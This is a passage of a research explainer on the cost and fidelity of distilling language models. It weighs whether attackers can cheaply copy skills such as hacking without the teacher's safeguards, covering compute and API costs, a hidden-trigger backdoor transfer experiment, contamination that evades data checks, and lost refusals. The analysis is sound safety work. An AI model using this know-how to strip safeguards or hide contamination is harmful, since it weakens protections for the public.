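Researchers measure computing work in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, while running it over the same text takes about 2 × N × D. Training takes more because the program must also work backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each weight.

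*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) applied these formulas to two models with 8 billion parameters each. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's student model learned from a later version of R1.

- Qwen3-8B: 6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion = 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 1.26 million hours on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.
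- The student: 2 × 685 billion × 600 million for the teacher's answers, plus 6 × 8 billion × 600 million for the student's training. The total is 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 622 hours.

The second figure is about 2,000 times smaller. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the two figures come to $3.8 million and $1,900. On graduate-level science questions, the models scored about the same (62% for Qwen3-8B and 61.1% for the student). On AIME 2024, the student scored 86% and Qwen3-8B scored 76%.

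But DeepSeek made its student by fine-tuning a Qwen3 model of that size that Alibaba had already pretrained, so the 622 hours came on top of the 1.26 million. Qwen3-8B is also an odd example of a model made without distillation, since Alibaba used larger Qwen3 models to train the small ones.

The ratio also rises with the amount the base model's developer spent on pretraining. For DeepSeek's student based on Llama 3.1 8B, the study's figures give a saving of about 900-fold. This is lower than for the student based on Alibaba's model only because Meta pretrained Llama on less than half as much text. The distillation itself cost nearly the same for both. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama student, the saving is about 6,200-fold.

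The estimate for the distillation step is rough too. DeepSeek reported 800,000 training samples for its first R1 students but no token count, so Wani and colleagues assumed 750 tokens per sample. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the figure at about 5,000, or 4 billion tokens in total. That is more plausible for long reasoning traces, and it makes the step almost seven times as expensive. But R1 is also much cheaper to run than Wani and colleagues assumed, because it uses only 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters for any one token.

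| Costs included | Operations | Compared with pretraining Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers and student's training, as Wani and colleagues estimate them | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 1/2,000 |
| The same, with 5,000 tokens per sample | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 1/300 |
| The same, with 5,000 tokens per sample and 37 billion active parameters | 4.9 × 10²⁰ | 1/3,500 |
| Also the base model's pretraining | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | about equal |
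| Also the teacher's training | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 4 times as much |

Only the total in the first row comes from the study. The others come from applying its formulas to the changed inputs, and the last also uses its figure of 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations for training the teacher.

The rows that leave out pretraining are the relevant ones for the safety argument, because they show what a distiller has to spend. Alibaba gives its base models away, so a distiller can download one without paying for the pretraining on 36 trillion tokens. The last row shows how much work other people had to do first.

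### The price of 16 million exchanges

Someone who distils a closed model has to buy its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges: about 150,000 by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together.

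Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, published three months before the accusation, gives a price of $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output. If every token were output, the bill would be:

- low estimate: 150,000 million tokens × $25 = $3.75 million
- high estimate: 400,000 million tokens × $25 = $10 million

The true figure was probably lower. In programming work, much of each exchange is files and earlier messages that the customer sends to the model, which count as input and cost less than output. If a quarter of the tokens were output, the average price would be $10 per million and the bill would be $1.5 million to $4 million. Input that the service has recently processed and stored costs only $0.50 per million, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. Anthropic did not say which Claude models the companies used, and resellers may have charged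 more or less than the list price.

DeepSeek's own distillation set was much smaller, yet it was enough to train all six of the original R1 students. At $25 per million, its 4 billion tokens would cost $100,000, or $15,000 with Wani and colleagues' shorter samples. Under Lambert's assumption, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far short of the R1 set. Lambert nevertheless expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next large model. A few billion tokens can greatly improve a small model's mathematics but make little difference to a large model that is already good at it.

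Training on the outputs can cost less than buying them. Suppose the student uses 30 billion parameters for each token and trains once on all 400 billion tokens. That takes 6 × 30 billion × 400 billion, or 7.2 × 10²², operations. On 1,000 H100s, at the speed Wani and colleagues assume, training would take a little over two days and cost about $160,000 at $3 per chip-hour. The fine-tuning itself needs fairly few advanced chips, but Anthropic's argument that extraction at scale requires access to them is true of a company that also pretrains its own base model and runs large-scale RL.

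### Beside a frontier developer's budget

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data in *The price of the frontier*. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. On H100s, 10²⁶ operations would take about 73 million hours, or $220 million at $3 an hour. The high estimate of the Claude bill is under 5% of that $220 million.

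But the final training run is only a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Developers also pay research staff, who accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

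Anthropic, the company that the distillers copied, spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. At the 2026 rate of total spending, $10 million covers about five hours of Anthropic's computing.

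| Expense | Cost |
|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens, as in DeepSeek's R1 set, at Opus 4.5's output price | $100,000 |
| 150 to 400 billion Claude tokens at the same price | $3.75 million to $10 million |
| The most expensive training runs | hundreds of millions of dollars |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | about $5 billion |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, 2025 | $7.33 billion |

The comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because $10 million of Claude's answers would not be enough to reproduce Claude. Anthropic's budget also paid for serving customers and for many models and experiments, while the distillers wanted help with a few skills, mainly programming and using software tools.

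Distillers still have to do some research. Epoch AI says that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the cost, but a model's answers do not reveal how its developer trained it. Epoch AI also finds that MiniMax and another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. Lambert describes distillation as a research problem in its own right, since good models can be bad teachers.

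Distillation does change how the money is spent. A company that wants to generate its own training data must buy or rent a large cluster of chips in advance, while a customer of a commercial service pays as it goes and can stop at any time. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". For Chinese companies, which face American restrictions on chips, access to that compute may matter more than the price.

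### How much computing it saves overall

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that an AI company that trains its own models needs several times less computing to reach a given level of broad ability if it uses a stronger rival's outputs. It doubted that the saving reaches tenfold, which was roughly the gap in computing it was writing about. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

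Epoch AI first estimated how much additional pretraining would have given DeepSeek's Qwen students the same scores. Distillation's saving was several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only several-fold on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This difference made Epoch AI wary of relying on single benchmarks, so it looked for evidence about models that perform well across many subjects.

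There is little evidence on how much computing distillation saves. Olmo 3, an open model from the United States, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the reduction due to distillation in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI acknowledges that neither the reduction in training data nor the reduction in model size converts neatly into computing, and it presents its conclusion as a weak guess.

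This estimate does not contradict the 2,000-fold figure. Wani and colleagues compared a finishing step with the pretraining that came before it. Epoch AI estimated how much of its own computing a company can replace with outputs from a better model when it wants a model that is good at nearly everything.

An attacker's situation may be closer to DeepSeek's when it trained its small student models than to MiniMax's. Someone who wants only one skill can download a base model and concentrate on that skill, and Epoch AI expects much larger savings in such cases. A narrow goal doesn't guarantee large savings, though. The saving was enormous in mathematics, which depends mostly on reasoning, but the science questions also require a good deal of knowledge, which is harder to fit into a small model.

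### Skills learned by reinforcement learning

The saving also depends on how the teacher acquired the skill. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that distilling abilities learned through RL is "much, much cheaper than the RL itself", especially when the student is the base model the RL started from. Redwood is interested in this because cheap distillation might let a developer copy a model's abilities, but not its bad tendencies, into a fresh model.

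Much of the computing in RL goes into failed attempts. Once the teacher can solve a problem, a distiller needs only the successful ones. This fits Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, in which a student quickly caught up with its RL-trained teacher, although that student learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than from its successful attempts.

Redwood Research is much less sure about pretraining. It expects distillation to save computing there too, but does not know whether distilling OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could produce an equally good base model with a fifth of the original computing. Copying only some of what a model learned in pretraining might take much less.

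So a distiller who starts with a good open-weight base model can save the most on the skills it lacks, which a frontier developer added to its own model through RL. But Lambert notes that a company still has to run RL itself to train the best models, and that most of the cost of RL comes from generating the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace.

### When the teacher doesn't exist yet

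All of these savings assume that the teacher already exists. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that assumption. The team, mostly at Apple, pretrained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned from the teachers' full probabilities.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. For ordinary training, the team used this one:

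L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The loss falls as N or D grows, but by less and less.

For distillation, the team fitted a longer formula that predicts the student's loss from the student's size, the number of tokens it learns from, and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data matter only because they determine that loss. The formulas matched the experiments to within about 1%.

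The researchers then compared the two methods at equal computing cost. Slightly simplified, the cost of distillation is:

cost = 6 × N_S × D_S + a × 2 × N_T × D_S + b × 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the sizes of the student and teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is the compute for running the teacher to produce probabilities for the student, and the third is the compute for training the teacher. Setting a or b to 0 leaves out compute that somebody else has already used or that will be shared across many uses.

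This table is for a student with 1 billion parameters that learns from 20 billion tokens, and a teacher with 7 billion parameters that trained on 140 billion. The last column shows how many tokens of ordinary text the student could have trained on with the same amount of computing.

| Teacher costs included | Total operations | Ordinary training for the same computing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 20 billion tokens |
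| Computing probabilities | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 67 billion tokens |
| Training the teacher | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 1 trillion tokens |
| Both | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1.05 trillion tokens |

If the teacher's compute is not counted, distillation and ordinary training can be compared on the same number of tokens, such as 20 billion each. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation produces a better student when the token budget is modest. Ordinary training catches up as the budget grows, but larger students need more tokens before it does. With enough text, ordinary training reaches the best performance the student's size allows, while distillation does so only with an ideally suited teacher.

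When the computing budget also had to cover the teacher's training, ordinary training always produced the better student. In the example, the distiller would spend about 98% of the computing on a teacher used only to guide a student through 20 billion tokens. Without a teacher, the student could train on 50 times as much text. Busbridge and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the opposite result would mean that training a student through a second model works better than training it directly for the goal.

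When a teacher model has other uses, a company can spread the teacher's cost over several students or over paying customers. Frontier developers often distil their own models because they need the large model anyway and can then produce the small ones cheaply.

The paper's way of counting costs carries over to a larger model fine-tuned on written answers, but its exact thresholds don't, because they come from small models learning from probabilities during pretraining. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the paper as a sign that the science needed to spread powerful AI cheaply was coming together. In *Import AI 400*, he describes AI systems moving from a few companies into the world as smaller models. But the paper also shows that this depends on someone continuing to build the large models.

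### Who pays for the teacher

Distillation is therefore cheapest for people who did not pay to develop the teacher. A developer that spends billions on research must recover the money from customers. A distiller who pays for access to the teacher is one of those customers and covers only a tiny share of the research, while one who uses an open-weight teacher contributes nothing. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of running Claude for customers. At that margin, a distiller who spent $10 million on Claude would contribute $8.5 million towards Anthropic's other expenses, which included at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use in those six months.

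The first premise holds in this sense, especially for a narrow skill. A small group, and many individuals, could afford the tens of thousands of dollars that an R1-sized set of answers would cost. Matching a frontier model across its full range of abilities is still very expensive for a company.

The low price also depends on what others release. Without a free base model, the distiller in the Qwen3 example would first need 1.26 million H100 hours of compute. Epoch AI notes that frontier companies could also keep their strongest models private or sell them only to selected customers, which would leave outsiders able to copy only the weaker ones. Outsiders already can't use some kinds of distillation. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger model that was still being trained, so the small models were trained on as much data as the large one. This method requires control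 of the larger model's training run.

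## How closely a student can match its teacher

According to the second premise, a student comes close enough to its teacher in the skills that matter. "Close" can mean several things here. A student might:

- write in the teacher's style, with the same tone, length and layout;
- score as well as the teacher on well-known benchmarks;
- perform as well as the teacher on tasks unlike those in its training data;
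- behave like the teacher in every respect, including its mistakes and refusals.

Students often achieve one of these and fall short of the next. The 2023 imitations of ChatGPT matched its style but not its scores. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME 2024, but it was much weaker at recalling medical concepts and little-known facts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that, on tests of such recall, this student consistently did worse than a related model trained with RL, and sometimes worse than the base model.

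Even a student that copes with new problems may handle them differently from its teacher. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the response patterns of people, R1 and R1's students on a range of problems. R1's pattern correlated at 0.52 with people's. The students' patterns correlated at only 0.32 with R1's, down from 0.39 before distillation, though a drop that small could be chance.

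The safety argument depends mainly on how well the student performs on unfamiliar tasks, because the task an attacker wants done will not be in any benchmark. The attacker does not need the teacher's tone and would not want a perfect copy, because it would refuse whatever the teacher refuses.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande and colleagues showed that a student can match its teacher's style much more closely than its skill. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before this training and 81% after it. ChatGPT itself used a list again 83% of the time when asked the same question a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

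In one example, the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Like ChatGPT, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors, which is why they rated the imitations so highly. GPT-4 made much the same judgements as the crowd workers.

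A test of factual questions, Natural Questions, gave a different picture:

| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers in the style of the test | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%. Broad imitation made both models worse, but imitation on a small set of relevant examples closed almost two thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. The study became known for the failure of broad imitation, but the success of targeted imitation matters more for an attacker who wants only one skill.

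Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that a little fine-tuning mainly helps it use them. Their imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than a pretraining set. They also warned that training a model to give answers it has no basis for may teach it to guess. They thought open developers would gain more from building better base models than from doing more imitation.

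### What changed after 2023

Imitation produced better results as base models improved. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), a survey of the research, cites an experiment in which 920 reasoning examples were enough for a 32-billion-parameter model to beat several models of the same size trained with RL alone. That is too few examples to have taught the model much mathematics, so it must have drawn on what it had already learned in pretraining.

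The teachers' answers also changed. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 gave conclusions with little working, while R1 writes a long reasoning trace in which it tries an approach, checks it and starts again. Students seem to learn mostly from this procedure. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on traces that ended in wrong answers, then tested it on the same problems. Its accuracy rose from about 13% to 34.6%, almost as much as with correct traces (36.4%), whereas a student that had memorised its training material would have repeated the wrong answers.

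Distillers also use more data and choose it more carefully. Epoch AI estimates that the dataset DeepSeek used to train R1's students had about 4 billion tokens, more than 25 times as many as the largest set in the 2023 study. About 600,000 of its 800,000 samples were reasoning examples that DeepSeek kept after filtering.

*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) found that some small students still copied the form of long reasoning without its logic. When asked to translate a polite Chinese phrase meaning "I am very pleased to serve you", one model wrote the translation and then kept going with "Wait" and "Alternatively", though there was nothing left to work out.

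### Scores of the R1 students

The students that DeepSeek made from R1 show how scores change with size, because they all had the same teacher and the same training samples. They date from January 2025, and better students exist now, but few later series are as easy to compare. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores for the teacher and the students based on Qwen:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
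|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH-500, where the problems are easier, but only about a third on AIME. Its GPQA score is inflated because the questions have four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. The 32-billion-parameter student keeps 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, the 7-billion-parameter student 52%, and the smallest 19%.

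Programming performance also falls steeply, so lost knowledge alone doesn't explain the small students' weaker results. Their starting points may be part of the explanation. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the two smallest as fine-tuned versions of Qwen's specialised mathematics models, which probably helped them more in mathematics than in programming or science.

A small student can partly make up for its weakness by attempting a problem many times. When DeepSeek had the 7-billion-parameter student attempt each AIME problem 64 times and took its most common answer, its score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, above R1's single-attempt score. With the same method, R1 reached 86.7% and the smallest student 52.7%. Repeated attempts help most when answers are short enough to compare or easy to check.

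### Why facts take up more room than procedures

A procedure such as long multiplication is a short set of rules that also works on numbers one has never seen, and a small model can learn those rules. A fact such as the year a particular museum opened has to be stored separately, because a model can't work it out by reasoning. If all we know is that the year lies between 1500 and 2025, picking out the right one from about 500 possibilities takes about 9 bits of information.

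*Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated from controlled experiments that a language model can store at most about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the smallest R1 student could store up to 3 billion bits and R1 about 1.3 trillion, roughly 450 times as many. R1 uses only a small part of its parameters for each word, but all of them seem to count for storage. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) found that a model's total number of parameters predicts its factual knowledge better than the number it uses for each word.

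Li tested this with 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did not score significantly higher than older ones of the same size. By contrast, research that Li cites found that capability per parameter, as measured by standard benchmarks, doubles about every three and a half months. If factual recall had improved at that rate, scores at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was about 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero.

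Small students lose obscure facts first. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references and found that accuracy depends on both model size and how often a topic appears in the training data. Larger models know about rarer topics. When a topic is too rare for a model's size, the model tends to make up plausible references.

The training method can add to the problem. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter student already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it further on a teacher's probabilities. It reasoned better than a student trained on the text alone, but learned facts more slowly. The student had already learned most of the facts that the teacher predicted confidently. For the rest, the teacher spread its probability over many words, which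 weakened the training signal for the right word by as much as half.

The researchers largely solved this by using the teacher's probabilities only where the teacher was confident, and ordinary text elsewhere. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, reasoning scores rose by 71% and factual recall fell by one percentage point. Better training can't increase how much the student can store, though. A distiller can connect the student to a search engine or a collection of documents, and Li cites evidence that looking facts up works where a model's memory fails.

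### The capacity gap

A student can also learn less from a teacher that is too far ahead of it than from a weaker one. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long reasoning traces with short ones, and solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for some of the students.

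| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions than from long reasoning traces, and the two smallest learned more from the weaker teacher. Larger students did better with long traces and the stronger teacher. Li and colleagues suspect that the small students lacked the background knowledge to follow the harder reasoning, since a small model specialised in mathematics had less trouble.

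The same thing happens in pretraining. As Busbridge and colleagues improved their teachers, the teachers' probabilities became harder for students to match, and beyond some point a better teacher produced a worse student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that either enlarging a teacher or training it longer can have this effect.

The gap may matter less in practice than these experiments suggest. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated part of the 2025 experiment and tested the students before fine-tuning as well. In most cases distillation had made the students worse, so the 2025 study had largely compared how much it harmed them. That study had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which excluded the harder examples that only the stronger teacher could provide.

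Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers were far ahead of students, and trained each student on every problem its teacher had solved. Among the tasks where distillation helped, the capacity gap still appeared in 8 of 11 when they compared teachers of different sizes, but in only 2 of 10 when they compared long and short reasoning. When one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students were better or equally good, mainly because it supplied more correct examples. Most of these results come from single training runs with small test sets.

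A distiller can work around the gap. Li and colleagues mixed one part long reasoning examples with four parts short ones and raised the 3-billion-parameter student's average score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) describes an older solution, in which a medium-sized model learns from the large teacher and then teaches the small student. An attacker who doesn't need the model to run on a phone can also choose a larger student.

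### Public benchmarks and unfamiliar tasks

Several findings suggest that distilled models look more capable on public benchmarks than on other tests. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek-V4, which DeepSeek's own report had shown competing with leading American models on many benchmarks. It did worse on several tests that the report had left out, including a software engineering test that CAISI had kept private and a set of cybersecurity challenges. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results. Overall, the model was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models since January 2026 have been only four months behind on average.

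But these comparisons are weak evidence about distillation itself, because DeepSeek-V4 is a large model that its developer pretrained, and a company can tune a model to benchmarks without a teacher. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable American companies do, and that distillation helps them with this. Epoch AI also suspects that distilled models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, and cites OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

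*What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* cites a 2025 study by researchers at Google and Berkeley that compared training methods by testing models on unfamiliar variations of the tasks they were trained on. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the variations by 3.5% to 11%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it by as much as 79.5%. The paper also cites an analysis in which the accuracy of R1's students fell by 6% to 14% on slightly reworded problems. In the tests of factual recall, the 32-billion-parameter student sometimes wrote "Wait", as R1 does when it changes course, and then stuck to its first answer.

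A student's benchmark scores can also rise because its teacher was trained on the test questions. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, deliberately trained a teacher on GPQA questions and then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's GPQA score rose from 26.3% to 31.3%, but it did not rise when the teacher had not seen the questions. A student trained only on number sequences written by the contaminated teacher gained 3.5 points, compared with 2 points for a student trained on the clean teacher's sequences. These gains are small, but developers usually check for contamination by searching the training data for test questions, and that search would find none in the student's data.

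### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Gudibande and colleagues expected the teacher's ability to roughly limit how capable its imitators could become. Later researchers have found exceptions. In some of Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the student predicted text better than its teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* reports that weak teachers can improve stronger students during pretraining.

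A teacher that solves a hard problem once in ten attempts can still supply a correct solution, if the distiller can tell which attempt succeeded. A student trained only on the successes may then solve such problems more often than the teacher. A student can also surpass a teacher by combining the strengths of several teachers, or by training further with reinforcement learning after distillation.

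### How much of a finished model comes from distillation

Lambert thinks distillation accounts for a shrinking share of the best open models' performance. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he describes it as a way to start a capability. A developer collects perhaps a million prompts with good answers from a stronger model and uses them for a first round of SFT. This helps most when the developer's model is entering a new field, such as research-level physics. The developer then spends a long time generating and filtering more data, followed by extensive RL on the model's own attempts. Before companies expanded RL, SFT provided a larger share of the final improvement.

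Lambert adds that open projects that publish their training data have struggled to use the newest models as teachers, and that a smaller teacher often works better. If so, a distiller may not need Claude or GPT, because open-weight models can be good enough teachers and are easier to work with. Epoch AI agrees that companies trying to catch up will probably still have to do reinforcement learning themselves.

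But RL works much better when the model can already solve some of the problems. RL reinforces successful attempts, so a model that hardly ever succeeds has little to learn from. DeepSeek first tried RL on base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* collects AIME 2024 results from teams that tried RL with small models:

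| Starting model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 69.8% |
| Qwen mathematics model of the same size, without distillation | not listed | 43.3% |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.3% and 43.1% (two teams) |

For the models with 7 billion parameters, RL after distillation added about 14 points, but a model trained with RL but not distillation scored about 26 points lower than one trained with both. Distillation's contribution therefore looks small if one counts only what RL added afterwards, and large if one considers what RL would have achieved without it. The comparison is rough because different teams used different methods, and the two results for the smallest student show how much the RL method matters. Mistral tried all the combinations itself on a larger model, and leaving out either step lowered the score by about 5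 points.

The debate matters for the safety argument because RL needs more computing power and expertise than SFT. If distillation only partly develops a capability and RL is needed for the rest, some attackers will be unable to complete it. But they can start with an open-weight model whose developer has already done extensive RL, and use distillation to add what it lacks.

### Which skills a student can match today

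A student can reliably match its teacher's style. It can also come close in mathematics and in programming problems with checkable answers, if it has a suitable teacher and enough parameters. For R1's students, about 14 billion parameters were enough to reach more than 80% of the teacher's scores in both. The later 8-billion-parameter student scored 86% on AIME 2024, so the size needed for a given level of mathematics has since fallen, and it will probably fall further. A much smaller student will know far fewer facts than its teacher, however good the training, although it can learn a narrow subject well or look things up.

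The evidence is weakest for long, unfamiliar tasks, where high benchmark scores may mislead. The second premise is therefore most secure for a narrow skill that depends more on method than on memory and produces results that are easy to check. Hacking may fit that description better than work that relies on a wide range of obscure knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's full range of abilities, but few attackers would need that full range.

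## Which safeguards pass from teacher to student

The third premise is that the student learns the teacher's skills without its safeguards. This is true of system safeguards, because they are not part of the teacher's answers and so training on those answers cannot reproduce them. People who distil R1, for example, do not get the risk control system that provided most of R1's protection against jailbreaks.

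Whether refusals pass to the student is less clear-cut. The teacher model generates them itself, so a student can learn them from examples. But a distiller who collects answers to programming or mathematics problems will seldom receive a refusal, and the usual quality checks remove most of those that do occur because they contain no working code or correct final answer.

### Refusals that the training data never show

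Mansurov and colleagues tested whether students can learn to refuse from training data that contain no refusals. They trained two small teachers to answer normally unless a prompt contained a hidden trigger, which made them refuse at least 99% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary text refused about 1% of prompts with the trigger, hardly more than before. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5% of prompts with the trigger. Knowledge of exam questions, however, passed to students through both text and probabilities.

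Whether a property passes from teacher to student probably depends on how often it shows in the teacher's answers. Extra knowledge changes the teacher's word choice in many places, but a conditional habit affects an answer only when its condition is met. Ordinary refusals are conditional too, since they appear only when a request looks harmful.

The result for probabilities may not apply to ordinary refusals. The most effective trigger consisted of common words such as "name" and "many", which also appeared in the students' training prompts, but harmless instructions contain nothing comparable to a dangerous request.

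### Failing to inherit refusals, and losing them

The claim that distillation removes safety can mean two things. The student may fail to inherit the teacher's refusals, which matters most if it starts as a base model with none of its own. Or it may start as an assistant that already refuses harmful requests, and become less likely to refuse them as it is trained on something else. This second effect may have nothing to do with the teacher, since ordinary fine-tuning on harmless material can also cause it. Distinguishing the two requires testing the student before distillation as well as after.

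*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models before and after DeepSeek turned them into students. After distillation, the models were generally less likely to refuse risky questions in Chinese, but the share of harmful answers fell in most of them. That share ranged from 0% to 17.8% before distillation and from 0% to 7.6% afterwards, although it rose in the Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. A model can respond to a risky question without saying anything harmful, so a drop in refusals can overstate the loss of safety.

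Other comparisons are just as mixed. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for ordinary assistants. But they leaked private information in 49.7% of one set of attacks, compared with 96.5% for the assistants. Jahan and Sun (2025) report in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* that a student trained only on a medical model's harmless answers gave unsafe replies to 86% of harmful prompts, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the student's starting model. However, the test had only 50 prompts, and the student resembled its teacher only loosely.

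### Less safe after harmless lessons

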